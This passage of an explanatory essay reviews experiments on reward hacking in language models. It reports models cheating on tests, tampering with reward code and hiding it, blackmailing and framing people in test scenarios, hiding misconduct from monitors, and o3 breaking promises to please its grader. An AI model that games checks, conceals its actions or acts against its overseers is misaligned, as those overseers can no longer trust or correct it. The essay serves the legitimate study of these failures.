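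Oversights can also become testable once someone reports them. After a user reported how Python's median function treats missing values, anyone who read the new warning in the manual could write a test for it. A discovery like this helps with every future patch that has the same fault, whoever writes it, but not with kinds of faults that nobody has discovered yet.

A company can also make matters worse by relying too heavily on an audit, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches its misconduct may learn to hide it from that monitor.

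### Misconduct that spreads beyond coding

Another reply to Cotra is that good behaviour may spread from one situation to others, just as bad behaviour does. In a November 2025 Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, for example, learning to cheat led to deception and sabotage.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the central part of it with a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They introduced errors into the tests for 103 programming problems. Their instructions to the model mentioned ways around the tests, such as ending the program before any test could run. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for passing. In the runs where the model discovered the cheating, it cheated almost every time by the end of training.

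They then looked for misconduct unrelated to tests. In one scenario, the model could blackmail someone to stop a company from installing a system that could detect misaligned AI. In another, the model was an assistant at a trading firm that would expand its AI programme if one more human manager broke the rules, and it could frame a colleague. A third set of scenarios came from an automatic auditor. Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in the runs where they never learned to.

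Inoculation prompting prevented most of this. Jose and Stastny told some models during training that cheating was acceptable. Those models still learned to cheat, but they did about as well on the other scenarios as models that had never cheated. This suggests that what spreads depends on what the cheating means in context as well as on the act itself. However, Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested.

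Learning to game doesn't always lead to broader misalignment either. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of gaming gave misaligned answers 0% of the time on the main test, the same as a comparison model. But an internal pattern associated with a toxic character was more active in the fine-tuned version, and the paper treats this as a possible early warning.

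If learning to game tests can change how a model behaves elsewhere, visible gaming is some evidence about conduct that nobody has checked. That supports the first reading, but it also makes broad correction more plausible, because fixing the tendency in one setting might reduce it in others.

### Corrections that spread, and how far

The most direct test of this is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), which trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded worse and worse behaviour, from flattering the user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of the code that calculated its reward, which it had never had in training. The model changed the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model without this training never increased its reward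 this way in 100,000 trials.

The researchers then trained away the flattery, the most visible fault, and tested the model again. It tampered with its reward substantially less often, although nobody had trained it not to, so the effect of the correction was not purely narrow. But the model still tampered sometimes, which suggests that the correction had not fully reversed the general tendency. General harmlessness training made no significant difference.

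This result makes the 0.2 in the calculation look too low. In the experiment, failures that nobody had trained against became less common, though some persisted. Someone who takes the result seriously might use 0.5 instead, which would raise the final chance from 22% to 42%.

Newer work also finds corrections that extend beyond the cases developers have caught. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tests a training method meant to suppress gaming without changing the reward or detecting any particular exploit. In its coding tasks, a model could earn full marks by writing a test function that always passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, up to about half of the model's answers combined such a function with a wrong solution. The new method reduced gaming under every set of instructions tested and preserved the improvement in accuracy. The experiments covered only one known exploit, so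 they don't show how the method would affect other kinds.

How much fixing visible failures reduces hidden ones may depend on which failures people catch. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses six toy environments with a monitor that misses some kinds of gaming. In one environment, which involved adding numbers, researchers swapped the kinds that the monitor could and could not detect, and the model still gamed about 60% of the time with the proposed remedy.

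### Corrections that work only in some situations

A model can also behave well wherever people usually test it and badly elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI models on examples of bad behaviour and tried several remedies. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model never gave a harmful or otherwise misaligned answer when asked what to do if bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the question was about a fishing trip.

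Another set of experiments used code with deliberate security holes. Training on such code alone makes these models misbehave in ordinary conversation, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues either mixed the code with examples of helpful conversation or trained on those examples afterwards. They then asked the models general questions, with and without instructions to format the answer as a piece of Python text, a format that resembled the original training.

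| How they trained GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers with the coding format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversation | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of helpful conversation | near zero | 0.41% |

A company that relied on the plain questions would have passed all three models, even though the first two still had a serious problem in the kind of setting where a coding agent works. Anthropic found something similar when conversation training fixed its model's behavior in conversation but not in programming.

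The last row is more encouraging than the others. Enough helpful conversation after the bad training removed nearly all the misconduct, even with the coding format, which the helpful examples did not use. The remaining rate was very small, though still about ten times the rate for plain questions. A fairly broad correction can therefore leave some misconduct in the situations that most resemble the original fault.

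Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models trained with an inoculating instruction gamed almost every task during training and almost none once researchers removed the instruction. *Countdown-Code* interprets this as evidence that the gaming depended on the prompt and had not become a lasting trait. But gaming that depends on a prompt may return with a similar one. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions, including some that meant the opposite of the original, could bring back misconduct in inoculated models. The problem was usually smaller when models trained on their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning.

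Jose and Stastny found a further reason to distrust tests of good behaviour. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described gaming as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses, hoping that it would then learn to game without becoming worse in other ways. The training seemed to work on every test of the model's opinions, as it approved of gaming when asked directly and defended that view in debate. But after reinforcement learning had taught it to game, it misbehaved more in other scenarios than models that had never read the documents, and every run with the documents scored worse than every run without them. The model's stated opinions about gaming did not predict how it would respond to later training.

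### Models that do what they think the grader wants

Cotra's argument depends on models basing their actions on what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this tendency in saved versions of OpenAI's o3. These versions came from a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, with no safety training.

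A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one whose goal is to please the grader whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each saved version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

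If a copy follows its developers, it should break the promise less often when it believes they value honesty. The late version of o3 did the opposite. It broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 as training went on.

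The late model might just have become more willing to follow anything it read, so the researchers also tested minor choices of coding style. Documents described the grader, the users and the developers as having different preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over the others'. When the documents described a conflict between users' and developers' preferences, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little.

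Training a model to game tests had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to game tests.

Correcting a visible failure may fix only that failure if the model acts on its beliefs about the grader. A penalty for lookup tables, for example, may teach it only that graders penalise lookup tables. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a model would do well on safety tests but could behave poorly where nobody grades it or where the grader makes mistakes. They cite earlier work in which safety training generalised worse when a model was more aware of its graders, but call this evidence preliminary.

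The 9% can also support a more hopeful view. Once the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it nearly always kept its promise. If a developer could make a model expect reward for honest work everywhere, the model might work honestly nearly everywhere. This is hard when the model correctly expects that nobody will check, as with a function whose tests contain no missing values.

### How closely these experiments resemble ordinary training

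Most of these experiments made misconduct far more likely than it is in ordinary training. Jose and Stastny's model could pass their altered tests only by cheating, and its instructions explained how. In a company's normal training tasks, most tests are sound and an honest solution earns the same reward as cheating. In 2024, the Anthropic researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told their model it was in training and gave it a hidden place to plan, but it still tampered with its reward very rarely. Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up small-scale and artificial. Training on one narrow kind of bad example probably also has a stronger and more distinctive effect than training on a mix of millions that includes a few of them.

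The experiments are therefore better evidence that these effects are possible than of how common they are. The o3 study comes closest to ordinary practice because a company ran the training to make a better model, not to demonstrate a problem. But customers never used those versions of o3. Safety training before release might weaken the tendency to follow the grader, which would be a broad correction, or it might mainly teach the model that graders reward good behaviour, which would be a narrow one.

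None of these experiments measured omissions, which were most of what METR's maintainers objected to. For oversights like submission D's, the best available sign of broad correction is that more capable models have smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results in *SpecBench*. But developers may have trained those models on similar hidden tests, and if so, the improvement was in kinds of failure they had already trained against. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, recommends that researchers who report gaming also report whether it continues after they close the loophole. Published results seldom include this, and for omissions researchers would also have to report which kinds of fault the developers had already worked on.
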